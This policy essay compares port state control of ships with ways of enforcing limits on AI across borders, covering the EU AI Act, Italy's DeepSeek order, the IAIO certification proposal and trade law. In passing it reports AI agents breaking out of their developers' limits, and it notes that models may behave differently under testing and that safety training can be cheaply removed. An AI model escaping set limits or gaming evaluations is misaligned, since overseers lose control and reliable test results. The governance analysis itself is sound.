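Officers may also have become stricter. Graziano and colleagues found significant differences between European countries in how often inspections led to a recorded fault or a detention, after allowing for differences in the ships. The number of faults and detentions correlated with the make-up of the inspection team, and the type of fault correlated less consistently with the officers' professional backgrounds. Some of this may be because authorities send bigger teams to worse ships. But a country could change its detention rate by staffing inspections differently, even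 if the same ships call at its ports.

The Paris MoU sees the higher rate as a possible sign of falling standards. David Hammond, who founded the campaign group Human Rights at Sea, is more certain and speaks of "slipping standards in the industry". They may be right, but the Paris MoU found no single convention or subject behind the increase, and either an ageing fleet or more thorough inspections could produce that pattern.

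Breaches of the Maritime Labour Convention made up between 20 and 22 per cent of all faults in each year from 2023 to 2025, so they rose roughly in line with other faults. Nearly half of the 10,734 labour faults in 2025 came under Title 4, which includes medical care and the prevention of accidents at work. Another 35 per cent concerned cabins, recreation and food. Only 11 per cent came under Title 2, which covers contracts, wages, hours and repatriation, where breaches such as unpaid overtime are harder to spot than a dirty galley. More than half of the Title 2 faults concerned the employment agreement itself.

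Changes in how officers classify faults can also create false trends. Faults under the watchkeeping chapter of STCW, the treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, fell from 1,118 in 2023 to 733 in 2025. That chapter includes rules on rest. Over the same period, faults filed under the "other" heading for the same treaty rose from 246 to 691, which suggests that much of the fall was due to relabelling rather than better conditions.

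### The 2024 campaign on wages and contracts

The Paris MoU's annual report does not break down detentions by convention. The nearest substitute is data from a joint campaign between September and November 2024, when officers under the Paris and Tokyo agreements asked the same ten questions about pay, contracts and insurance during their inspections. They completed the questionnaire on 3,863 ships in the Paris region (Paris MoU, *Report of the 2024 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on Crew wages*, 2025) and 6,580 in Asia and the Pacific (Tokyo MOU, *Report of the 2024 Concentrated Inspection Campaign (CIC) on Crew Wages*, 2025). The table gives the share of ships that failed on each question, excluding ships to which the question did not apply.

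| What officers checked | Failed, Paris region | Failed, Tokyo region |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have signed the employment agreement | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| Seafarers can see their terms of employment on board | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| Standard agreements are available in English | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| The agreement has every element the Convention requires | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| The details in the agreement comply with the Convention | 1.6% | 1.4% |
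| Seafarers are paid at least monthly | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Seafarers receive a monthly account | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Pay matches the agreement | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Deductions from pay are lawful | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Proof of insurance for death and disability | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Proof of insurance for repatriation | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Officers detained 30 of the Paris ships (0.78 per cent) and 21 of the Tokyo ships (0.32 per cent) over at least one of these subjects. These made up 18 per cent of all detentions during the Paris campaign's inspections and 9 per cent during Tokyo's. Authorities around the southern and eastern Mediterranean also took part, and the Med MoU's *First results of the 2024 CIC* (2025) links four detentions among 556 ships to the campaign.

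Both the Paris and Tokyo authorities described compliance as good overall, and in the Tokyo region it was better than in any campaign since 2017. But the Tokyo MOU also gives reasons to distrust the wage results. Officers had one hour for the questionnaire, so the authorities had them only spot-check pay. A full check would mean comparing each seafarer's contract and pay slips with the ship's movements, rest records and any extra duties, and contracts on one ship often differ by nationality.

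Suppose a deck hand's contract sets a 48-hour week and US$5 for each extra hour. The deck hand works 75 hours a week for four weeks, but the pay slip shows only 60 of the 108 overtime hours. The company pays on time and at the right rate, and the slip adds up, yet the deck hand is owed another US$240. An officer would have to reconstruct four weeks of work to notice. The Tokyo MOU concludes that failure to pay full wages may be more common than the campaign found.

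The campaign also happened to show how much officers normally miss. In the Paris region, they recorded 668 faults on these subjects, up from 257 in the same three months of 2023. In the Tokyo region, the rate of such faults rose from 2.7 to 12 per cent. Contracts cannot have become that much worse in a year. The Paris MoU suggests that the increase came from where officers looked, because an initial inspection does not require them to check whether contracts comply. If the true number of faults was about the same in both years, ordinary inspections found fewer than two-fifths of the faults the campaign found in the Paris region and fewer than a quarter in the Tokyo region.

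Cases of outright non-payment in the Paris region rose less in absolute terms, from 11 to 23, and in each year four of them were grounds for detention. Perhaps inspectors learn of the worst cases even without a campaign, because the crew complains.

The campaign's counts suggest that faults may have been related to a flag's white, grey or black status, or to whether its State had ratified the Convention, although the Paris MoU saw no such pattern. Of the 43 faults serious enough for detention, nine were on ships from Cameroon, the Comoros and Guinea-Bissau, where the Convention was not in force. These flags together account for only about 1 per cent of inspections. Six more were on ships from Tanzania, which had ratified the Convention and had an even smaller share of inspections. The counts should be read with caution because one bad ship can have several faults, but they point to a few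 weak registries more than to the effect of ratification.

### Whether owners keep faults fixed

Comparing successive inspections of the same ship gives better evidence of cause and effect. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) made this comparison using Swedish records from 1996 to 2001. Across 874 repeat inspections, the number of reported faults was 63 per cent lower at the next inspection.

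The study had no comparison group of similar uninspected ships, so inspections may not account for all of the improvement. A ship in an unusually bad state at the first inspection would tend to look better at the second even if its owner did nothing. Ships that owners scrapped or moved elsewhere had no second inspection to record.

The same researchers later separated faults by type. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) uses 42,071 inspections by Indian Ocean authorities between 2002 and 2009, more than half of them in Australia, to estimate how much a fault at one inspection raised the chance of a fault of the same type at the next.

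| Type of fault | Increase in the chance of finding it again |
|---|---|
| Fire and safety equipment | 16.9 percentage points |
| Working and living conditions | 16.4 points |
| Stability and structure | 15.7 points |
| Certificates | 6.1 points |

An increase of 16.4 percentage points is large, because the average chance of a fault in working and living conditions was about 13 per cent. Faults in certificates, which are easier to put right, recurred less. Age mattered even more, with ships over 25 years old 28 percentage points more likely than new ones to have a fault in working and living conditions.

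The two studies are compatible, since a ship might go from eight faults to three, a fall of about 63 per cent, and still have a dirty galley at both inspections. Owners seem to correct much of what officers write down, but living conditions on bad ships often stay poor. The same faults may also recur in the records because officers check old problems first when they return.

Both studies use data from before the Maritime Labour Convention took effect, when port States had only the narrower labour powers of Convention No. 147. They offer some evidence on whether inspections get cabins repaired, but cannot show what the newer rules on wages and contracts achieved. In the Indian Ocean data, the share of inspected ships with a fault in working and living conditions rose from 10.6 per cent in 2002 to 15 per cent in 2009. It is again unclear whether conditions worsened or officers paid more attention.

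### Accidents prevented

The case for port inspections is stronger on safety. *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) combined records of more than half a million ship arrivals with insured values for ships, cargoes, pollution and harm to third parties. It estimated that an inspection saves an average of $70,000 to $190,000 in accident costs, depending on the type of ship. The median saving was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of ships with large potential losses account for much of the benefit. Savings were higher for older and larger ships, and for ships whose flag or classification society was unknown.

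*Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry* (Knapp, 2020) estimates that inspections prevent yearly accident costs equal to 25 to 40 per cent of the total value at risk worldwide. When the pandemic reduced inspections in 2020, the costs prevented fell by an estimated 6 to 11 per cent. These figures come from a statistical model, since nobody can observe a prevented accident, but they rest on far more data than anything available on wages.

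Inspections could probably prevent more accidents than they do. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) studied over 400,000 ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007 and found that authorities could improve inspections considerably by considering accident risk more explicitly when choosing ships. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2020) treats detention risk and accident risk separately and recommends concentrating on ships where both are high. A ship's detention record is therefore an imperfect guide to accidents, even though most inspection work concerns safety, and it may well be a worse guide to whether the crew gets paid.

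Fatigue is both a safety problem and a labour problem. Accident data include the loss when a tired officer runs a ship aground, but not the officer who works 90 hours a week for years without an accident. The accident studies therefore cannot show whether most crews are better rested or better paid. Cases like the *MSXT Emily* show that detention can settle a wage debt, but they do not show that fewer owners now run up such debts.

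### What seafarers report

Helen Sampson and colleagues at Cardiff University's Seafarers International Research Centre surveyed seafarers in 2011 and again in 2016, before and after the Convention came into force. In *Changes in Seafarers' Health 2011–2016* (2017), they reported that recent symptoms of anxiety and depression had become more common. This counts against the claim that the Convention transformed life on board, but it is weak evidence that the Convention failed. Workloads, time in port and contact with home also affect mental health, and conditions might have deteriorated further without the Convention.

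Later surveys describe current conditions better than they measure change. More than 9,000 seafarers answered a World Maritime University survey, which Carrera-Arce and colleagues published in 2024, and they reported working about 75 hours a week on average. That exceeds the Convention's limit on hours of work, but a flag State can allow it if it regulates hours of rest instead. The Mission to Seafarers, a welfare charity, has published a quarterly index of seafarers' happiness only since 2015, so there is no score from before the Convention. Seafarers also choose whether to respond. Those with the worst employers may be too frightened or lack the internet access to do so, or they may be especially keen to complain.

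Fieldwork helps to explain why inspection results look so much better than some seafarers' accounts. Before the Convention took effect, Michael Bloor and colleagues at the Cardiff centre watched port officers inspect ships in Britain, India and Russia and found that practice differed between countries. The World Maritime University interviews on false rest records suggest that an inspection may be clean because the crew knows what the officer wants to read.

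### A middle standard or compliance on paper

*Flagging Standards* (2006), by the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre, makes the best-known case that access rules raise standards. Owners move to open registries to cut costs, which gives those registries a reason to regulate lightly. But ports can detain substandard ships, unions can refuse to handle them, and industry associations can exclude their owners. A registry whose ships keep facing these penalties loses customers, so it adopts the standards needed to avoid them but has little reason to go further. DeSombre therefore argued that open registries would move towards the middle rather than race to the bottom or the top.

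Her book appeared in the year the ILO adopted the Convention, so later events are a fair test of its argument. The argument has held up well for the large open registries, which ratified early and now have respectable inspection records. It also fits the poor records of some smaller flags, because a registry whose customers seldom need to use ports with strict inspections has less to lose from a poor record.

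Critics doubt that a respectable inspection record means decent conditions. Hammond of Human Rights at Sea sees "little change over the decades". Inspections may have taught owners mainly how to pass them, by getting contracts signed, posting the insurance certificate and making the recorded hours add up. The Tokyo MOU's doubts about its wage results support this view.

Differences in what a port officer can easily check explain much of this disagreement. DeSombre's mechanism should work well for fire doors, certificates and signed contracts, because an owner who neglects them risks having the ship detained, but badly for overtime and rest, because an owner can neglect those and still pass inspection. The 2024 campaign fits this pattern. About 98 per cent of ships had properly signed contracts, but officers had no time to establish whether most crews received everything they were due under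 them.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that port enforcement has reduced accidents, got many visible faults corrected, and pushed the large open registries to protect their records. It has also recovered wages for particular crews. Its effect on pay and working hours across the fleet remains unknown, and the crews with the most to gain often work on ships that avoid strict ports.

Comparing ships whose flag States ratified the Convention with ships whose flag States did not is a poor test of enforcement, because Article V(7) puts both groups under the same pressure to improve whenever they visit a ratifying State. Equal conditions on the two groups could mean that the Convention worked on both or failed on both.

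A randomized trial would give a clearer answer. Among ships already due for inspection, an authority could pick half at random for a thorough check of wages and hours, with private interviews, and give the others the usual inspection. Officers would still respond to complaints on every ship. Six months later, researchers could ask both groups of crews for their pay slips and bank records, away from the ship and the company. Because the ships were chosen at random, a difference in pay between the groups would be hard to attribute to anything but the thorough check. Researchers could also calculate the difference separately for ships flying flags of convenience.

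The trial would need to be large, but it would be possible. If 10 per cent of ships underpaid their crews and a thorough check reduced that to 7 per cent, about 1,350 ships in each group would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need more ships to allow for crews that did not reply, and still more to compare flags. The Paris region's officers questioned crews and checked papers on 3,863 ships in three months of 2024.

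## Choosing where limits on AI could be checked

Port officers can enforce labour standards on foreign ships because ships have to enter ports to earn money. A government that limits how developers build or use AI also has to deal with people abroad, but it has no obvious equivalent of a port. Suppose one country requires six months of safety tests before a developer may release an advanced model, and its neighbour requires none. Developers might move to the neighbour, and investors might prefer its firms. Even if nobody moved, the neighbour's companies and armed forces would get new models six months earlier.

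The fear of such losses affects policy before anyone leaves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites reporting that lobbyists in the US Congress appear to have reversed a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China. The Maritime Labour Convention faced the same kind of problem, because shipowners could register their ships in States with weaker rules. Article V(7) removed part of the reward for doing so by applying one standard to ships in ratifying States' ports, whatever their flag. To copy that method for AI, governments would need a checkpoint under a State's control that developers must pass through to earn money.

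### Four candidates

| Point of access | What someone checks | Who checks | What refusal costs the developer | Main ways round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of AI services to users | The model, its documents and its safety tests | A market regulator | Revenue from that country | Foreign accounts, resellers, downloadable models |
| Supply of chips and cloud computing | The buyer, the location and the use of the chips | Export authorities, chip makers, cloud companies | The means to train or run large models | Smuggling, renting abroad, splitting up the work |
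| Import of goods made with AI | Which models the manufacturer used | Customs and importers | Business customers who export | Concealing which model was used |
| Finance and insurance | The developer's conduct, or its country's rules | Investors, banks, insurers | Capital, payments or cover | State funding, other lenders, shell companies |

The sale of services is the closest equivalent to a port call. A regulator can test the model itself, as an officer inspects a ship, and can test it again when the developer releases a new version. The developer may have no staff or property in the country, but it often depends on businesses that do, such as app stores, payment processors and cloud hosts. A developer loses more from being refused access to a market where it has large sales. A company that earns €2 billion a year in a market will put up with expensive tests to stay there, but a company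 with no customers there loses nothing if it is shut out, like a shipowner whose ships never visit Australia.

A check on sales comes late, because the developer has already built the model. Controls on chips act earlier, and are more like refusing to sell engines to a shipyard than inspecting a ship in port. The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the terms several times. Very few companies can make such chips, so a small group of governments can control the supply. Control is harder after the sale, because smugglers move chips through third countries and a developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. A developer could also split a training run between several data centres so that each part stays below the size that triggers a check.

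*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking how buyers use exported chips instead of banning sales to whole countries. American companies could then sell more chips, and their government could still learn whether anyone was using them for forbidden work. Such checks would be closer than a ban to inspecting individual ships, but the buyer's country would have to tolerate them.

No country appears to refuse goods because a manufacturer used an unapproved AI model, but some refuse goods because of how they were made. Under a 2021 American law, customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang involved forced labour, and they bar it unless the importer proves otherwise. A similar rule for AI would be difficult to enforce. If a factory in an unregulated country used an unapproved model to design a washing machine's motor, the machine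 would carry no sign of it. Customs officers would have to rely on the manufacturer's records, and port officers' experience with seafarers' rest records suggests that these may be unreliable. Refusal would also hurt the manufacturer first, and would affect the model's developer only if the manufacturer switched to another model.

Finance has one working example of such a check. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred American investors from certain deals with Chinese companies that develop AI models using more than a set amount of computation. The main threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training. The rule is meant to deny China military advantages rather than to make models safer, but it shows that a government can require investors to ask about a technical threshold before they invest. However, a developer with a rich parent company or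 state support can do without American money.

Insurance is a weaker check on AI than on shipping. A ship needs certificates of insurance to trade, so an insurer that withdraws cover can keep the ship out of port. AI developers generally have no comparable duty to insure against harm their models might cause. A government would have to create that duty before an insurer's refusal of cover could keep a model off the market.

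### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is the most developed example of a check on sales. It applies to a company that places a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like those behind chatbots) on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. The Act applies whether or not the developer's home country has similar rules, so a developer gains no exemption in Europe by moving to a country without them. To that extent, the EU has adopted the substance of Article V(7) without a treaty.

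According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act also covers providers and users in other countries if their AI system's output "is used in the Union". The European Commission's *Recital 22* explains that this is meant to prevent circumvention of the Act. For example, a Spanish bank might send loan applications to a contractor outside the EU, which scores them with an AI system and returns only the scores. The system would affect people in the EU even though nobody had sold it there.

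The recital describes output that the provider or user *intended* for use in the EU, whereas the article requires only that someone uses it there. If a Brazilian company produces an AI assessment for a Brazilian client who later sends it to Lisbon, the article's wording seems to cover the company, but the recital's does not. A recital can guide a court's reading but doesn't override the article, so the reach of the rule remains somewhat uncertain.

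The output rule refers to AI systems, meaning finished applications, not the general-purpose models underneath them. Many of the duties it would extend abroad have also not yet taken effect. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score loan applications, will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

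### The authorised representative

Article 54, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documents and met its other duties, keep copies of the documents for the authorities and answer their requests. The European Commission's *Article 22* contains a similar duty for high-risk systems.

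The developer chooses and pays the representative, which creates the same conflict of interest as in ship certification. But if the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, the Act requires it to end the mandate and tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, why. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists both this duty and an exemption for open-source models, which doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU.

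For a general-purpose model, the representative may be the only company in the EU with such a duty. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act's categories of importer and distributor apply to AI systems but not to general-purpose models. Therefore, no importer has to check a foreign model's papers before European customers start using it.

Missing documents can be enough to keep a high-risk AI system off the market. The European Commission's *Article 83* requires national authorities to order a provider to correct formal faults, such as a missing representative or unavailable documents, and to restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system if the fault continues. An authority can find such a fault without testing the system, just as a port officer can see that a ship has no insurance certificate without inspecting the engine.

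### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They form a sequence, although the Commission need not use every step.

1. **Request information.** Under Article 91 the Commission can require documents that show whether a provider complies.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92.
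3. **Request measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.
4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports.

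The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, or 3 per cent of its turnover, while one with €100 million could face €15 million, or 15 per cent. A small foreign developer therefore risks losing a larger share of its turnover, provided that the Commission can collect the fine.

Even the strongest measure differs from detention, because a port officer can physically keep a ship in the harbour, while the Commission asks the provider to withdraw the model and can fine it for refusing. That should work well against a company with European offices and customers, but less well against one with neither. If the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a recall cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

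So far the Commission has mainly asked for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests to 29 August 2026 and describes two sets. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and concerned safety, security, external testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Each request had to set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

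Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. He founded a firm that acts as a representative for GPAI providers, so he has probably seen a request, but he also has a commercial interest in companies taking the requests seriously. He reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. These could matter as much as the formal powers, because complaints from crews have uncovered many of the worst cases in shipping.

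The Commission has also threatened to act against AI models. After AI agents broke out of the limits their developers had set, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. The Commission declined to tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU.

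The Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It appears to have imposed no fine, restriction or recall under the new powers by early December 2026. Four months is too short to conclude much from that, but it means nobody yet knows how a large foreign developer would respond to an order.

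### Italy's order against DeepSeek

Italy offers an earlier test of a refusal, though under data protection law. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly became popular worldwide. On 28 January the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

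The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores by the time of the order, but people in Italy could still use the chatbot's website, and those who already had the app could keep using it. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its model R1, and within days of the model's release, American cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, were offering it from their own servers. An Italian business could use R1 through them without sending any data to DeepSeek, which addressed the Garante's concern about privacy. If the order had instead concerned a dangerous capability of the model, access through other companies would have defeated its purpose.

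The same authority had more success with OpenAI. When it issued a similar order over ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI itself blocked Italian users. The company then changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service after about four weeks. OpenAI wanted to stay in the European market and accepted that European law applied. Its model was also available only through services that the company or its partners controlled.

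DeepSeek was later more willing to deal with Italian officials. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case in June 2025 over the chatbot's warnings about false answers, and closed it early in 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings. The first order did little to stop people from using the chatbot, but a foreign developer that claims to be outside a country's jurisdiction may still come to cooperate with its regulators if it wants customers there.

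### Certifying countries instead of models

The AI Act and the Italian orders deal with one company at a time. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed checking whole countries. States would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries whose regulation of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. The proposal does not cover AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

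A country would need both suitable laws and the capacity to enforce them. As an example of such laws, the proposal describes three kinds of licence:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence to build and release a model trained with more than, for instance, 10^24 operations. It would have to describe the training, data and hardware in advance, and the developer or an outside party would assess the risks.
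- **Companies.** A company that trained models with more than a set amount of computing would have to show that its security was adequate and that it had complied in the past.
- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for every chip it bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers or projects.

The figures are illustrations, and Trager and colleagues expected the first to change as training became more efficient. It was already low in 2023. Researchers estimate that training GPT-4, released that year, took about 20 times as many operations.

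The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic form in which each member would choose whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong form, a country would have to write the restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker usually requires governments to agree to act, and each would rather leave that to others. Under the strong form, the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to agree in order to stop them. Article V(7) of the Maritime Labour Convention similarly gives port States no choice to be more lenient with ships from countries that have not ratified it.

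The strong form is also harder to start and could collapse more easily. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few large markets left, the others might drop the compulsory restrictions one after another.

### What the proposal takes from other industries

The IAIO is modelled on arrangements in three other fields, where an international body judges countries, and national authorities or businesses act on its judgement.

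| Field | What the international body does | What follows for a country that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight | Authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines |
| Shipping | The International Maritime Organization audits member States | Port States can delay, detain or refuse its ships |
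| Finance | The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) assesses rules against money laundering and whether they work | It can go on a public "grey" or "black" list, which makes banks and governments more cautious |
| Proposed for AI | The IAIO would certify each country's regulation | Members would refuse its AI products and could refuse to sell it chips |

Trager and colleagues cite results from these regimes as grounds for optimism. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, and compliance with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of the improvement in air safety. The rise in FATF compliance shows that countries changed their laws and procedures, but not that criminals laundered less money, and Trager and colleagues admit that the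 FATF's effect on laundering is hard to assess. Similarly, a ship can hold a valid certificate while its crew is not properly paid.

The IAIO proposal borrows the audit of States from shipping. Port inspectors, by contrast, judge the individual ship, so a ship with a bad flag can still pass. An IAIO member would shut out every developer in an uncertified country, including careful ones, while a careless developer in a certified country could sell freely until that country's regulator noticed.

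According to the Paris MoU's figures, a rule that admitted white-listed flags and refused all others would have let in most of the ships that officers detained between 2023 and 2025. It would also have turned away Cameroonian ships, though 94 of the 138 inspections of those ships did not end in detention. Judging AI developers by country could produce smaller errors, because a country has far fewer developers than a flag has ships, and they may vary less. Some check on individual models would still be useful.

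Trager and colleagues had a good reason to leave inspection to national regulators. An inspector who studies an advanced model's training could learn valuable or dangerous techniques, whereas a port officer who tours a ship does not learn how to build a better one. Governments would hesitate to let foreign officials see those techniques. Under the proposal, a developer's home regulator would examine the sensitive material, and the IAIO would mostly oversee the regulator. Countries without the necessary staff could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies.

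### Replies and later proposals

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. The first global summit, held in Britain in November 2023, produced a joint declaration on AI risks but no organisation, and governments do not appear to have created one since. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested that a few major countries could begin and use their trade policies to draw in others. The EU, a large market, acted alone in passing the AI Act, but it does not certify other countries' AI regulation or require them to copy its import rules.

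Later writers have kept parts of the idea but changed what members would have to do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews treaty proposals including the IAIO, recommends a conditional treaty. Above a threshold of computing power, developers would submit to audits by a network of government AI safety institutes, which could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The check would again apply to individual projects rather than countries, and it would take place before a model is finished rather than at the point of sale.

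*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, with a draft agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the training of more capable general models and some of the research behind it. States outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. The IAIO would offer outsiders access to a market in return for regulation, while this coalition would mainly try to keep them from acquiring the means to build dangerous systems. The paper proposes starting with transparency measures because governments do not yet have the will for the full agreement.

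*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chip controls can only buy time, because a dangerous model needs fewer chips as training methods improve, and anyone can already download capable models. It therefore proposes controlling market access. A coalition of democracies would admit only AI services with verifiable safety, and would use "digital border measures" against uncertified AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Cryptographic records would show where a service came from, and payment systems could apply the coalition's conditions automatically, so the proposal combines checks on sales with checks on finance. Using payment systems is promising because even a provider with no office in a country usually needs a way to collect its customers' money, though this would not reach free downloads.

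None of these proposals has become a treaty. They differ largely in when the check would happen. A sales ban cannot undo harm that a model does before it is sold, for example during testing or internal use, so those who fear such harm favour controls on chips and training. If the main danger comes from widespread use, a check at the point of sale may be early enough.

### Barring goods for how they were made

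A government that refuses foreign AI products may have to defend the refusal at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trade lawyers distinguish rules about a product's characteristics, such as a ban on toys with lead paint, from rules about how it was made (its "process and production methods"), such as a ban on toys made by children, which may be identical to other toys. Governments have more trouble justifying the second kind of rule because it uses market access to influence what happens in another country.

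An AI check could cover either a product itself or how it was made. If a regulator tests a chatbot and finds that it helps users make a nerve agent, the fault is in the product. If customs officers refuse a washing machine because its designers used a model from an uncertified country, the machine may be safe. The IAIO proposal includes refusals of this second kind, which are its most ambitious and legally weakest part.

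Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions would probably be lawful. The WTO's agreements on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A WTO panel decides whether a measure is necessary by considering the importance of the interest at stake, how much the measure helps protect that interest, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Rules that follow an international standard are easier to defend, and the IAIO would supply one.

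The requirement that a measure contribute to its purpose is easier to meet for a dangerous chatbot than for the washing machine, because keeping the chatbot out protects users directly. Refusing the washing machine would protect people from the model that helped design it only by putting pressure on the country where the developer works. A panel might accept that argument, but it would want evidence that the pressure was likely to succeed.

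The most useful precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could, in principle, restrict imports for such a reason, but found that the American rule discriminated unjustifiably. Its objections included that the rule excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country, and that the United States had pressed other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own. The United States then accepted programmes that were comparably effective and let in shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods, and the revised rule survived a second challenge in 2001.

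This is a serious warning for a system that certifies only countries. A developer in an uncertified country could show that its model had passed every test members required and argue that refusing the model served no safety purpose. Members would have a stronger case if they let such a developer apply for an individual inspection, as port States in effect do for ships from non-ratifying countries.

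Trager and colleagues also rely on the WTO's national security exceptions. The one most likely to help covers action in time of war or another emergency in international relations, and a WTO panel held in 2019 that a government cannot simply declare that such an emergency exists. Ordinary competition over AI might not qualify. Any ruling could also take a long time to have effect. The Appellate Body has no judges and has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often block the ruling by appealing.

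### Drafting a clause

The following clause adapts Article V(7) to AI. It is an exercise, and no government has proposed it.

> Each party shall apply the safety requirements of this Agreement to every covered model that a provider makes available in that party's market. A model developed in a State that is not a party shall not receive more favourable treatment than a model developed in a State that is a party. A provider from a State that is not a party may show by individual inspection that its model meets the requirements.

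The last sentence is there because of the shrimp case. The clause would also need an annex of definitions, since an officer can't apply most of its terms as written.

| Term | A possible test | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | Pass marks on named tests, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses | A model may behave differently during a test, and tests go out of date |
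| Covered model | Training above a set number of operations, or a score above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities | Better methods produce the same abilities with less computing |
| Provider | Whoever controls the weights or decides to release the model | Several companies may train, adapt and host it |
| Makes available | A set number of users in the country, or any public download | Users can hide their location |
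| Developed in | The country where most of the training operations took place | Training can be spread over several countries |
| More favourable treatment | The same tests, pass marks, deadlines and access to evidence | An inspector may be unable to visit a foreign developer or read its internal records |
| Individual inspection | A fixed set of tests on the version that customers will use | The provider can change the model afterwards |

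"Provider" would need a careful definition, because the Maritime Labour Convention's broad definition of "shipowner" has no easy equivalent in AI. An AI developer in an unregulated country could publish a model's weights and let a small company in a member country adapt and sell it. If the small company counts as the provider, it becomes responsible for a model that it did not train and may not be able to test. If the original developer counts, the member country has to pursue a developer that may have sold nothing there.

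Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company could remove a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of that amount without becoming a provider, so an agreement on safety would need a second test based on how the model's behaviour had changed.

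Inspectors would also need to know whether the model they were checking was the one that had passed inspection. A model has no equivalent of a ship's permanent IMO number, and its provider can alter it overnight without changing its name. Members could require providers to register a fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters a single number. The fingerprint would show that a model had changed but not whether the change mattered, so members would still have to decide which changes require a new inspection.

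## Testing whether market checks would stop defection on AI

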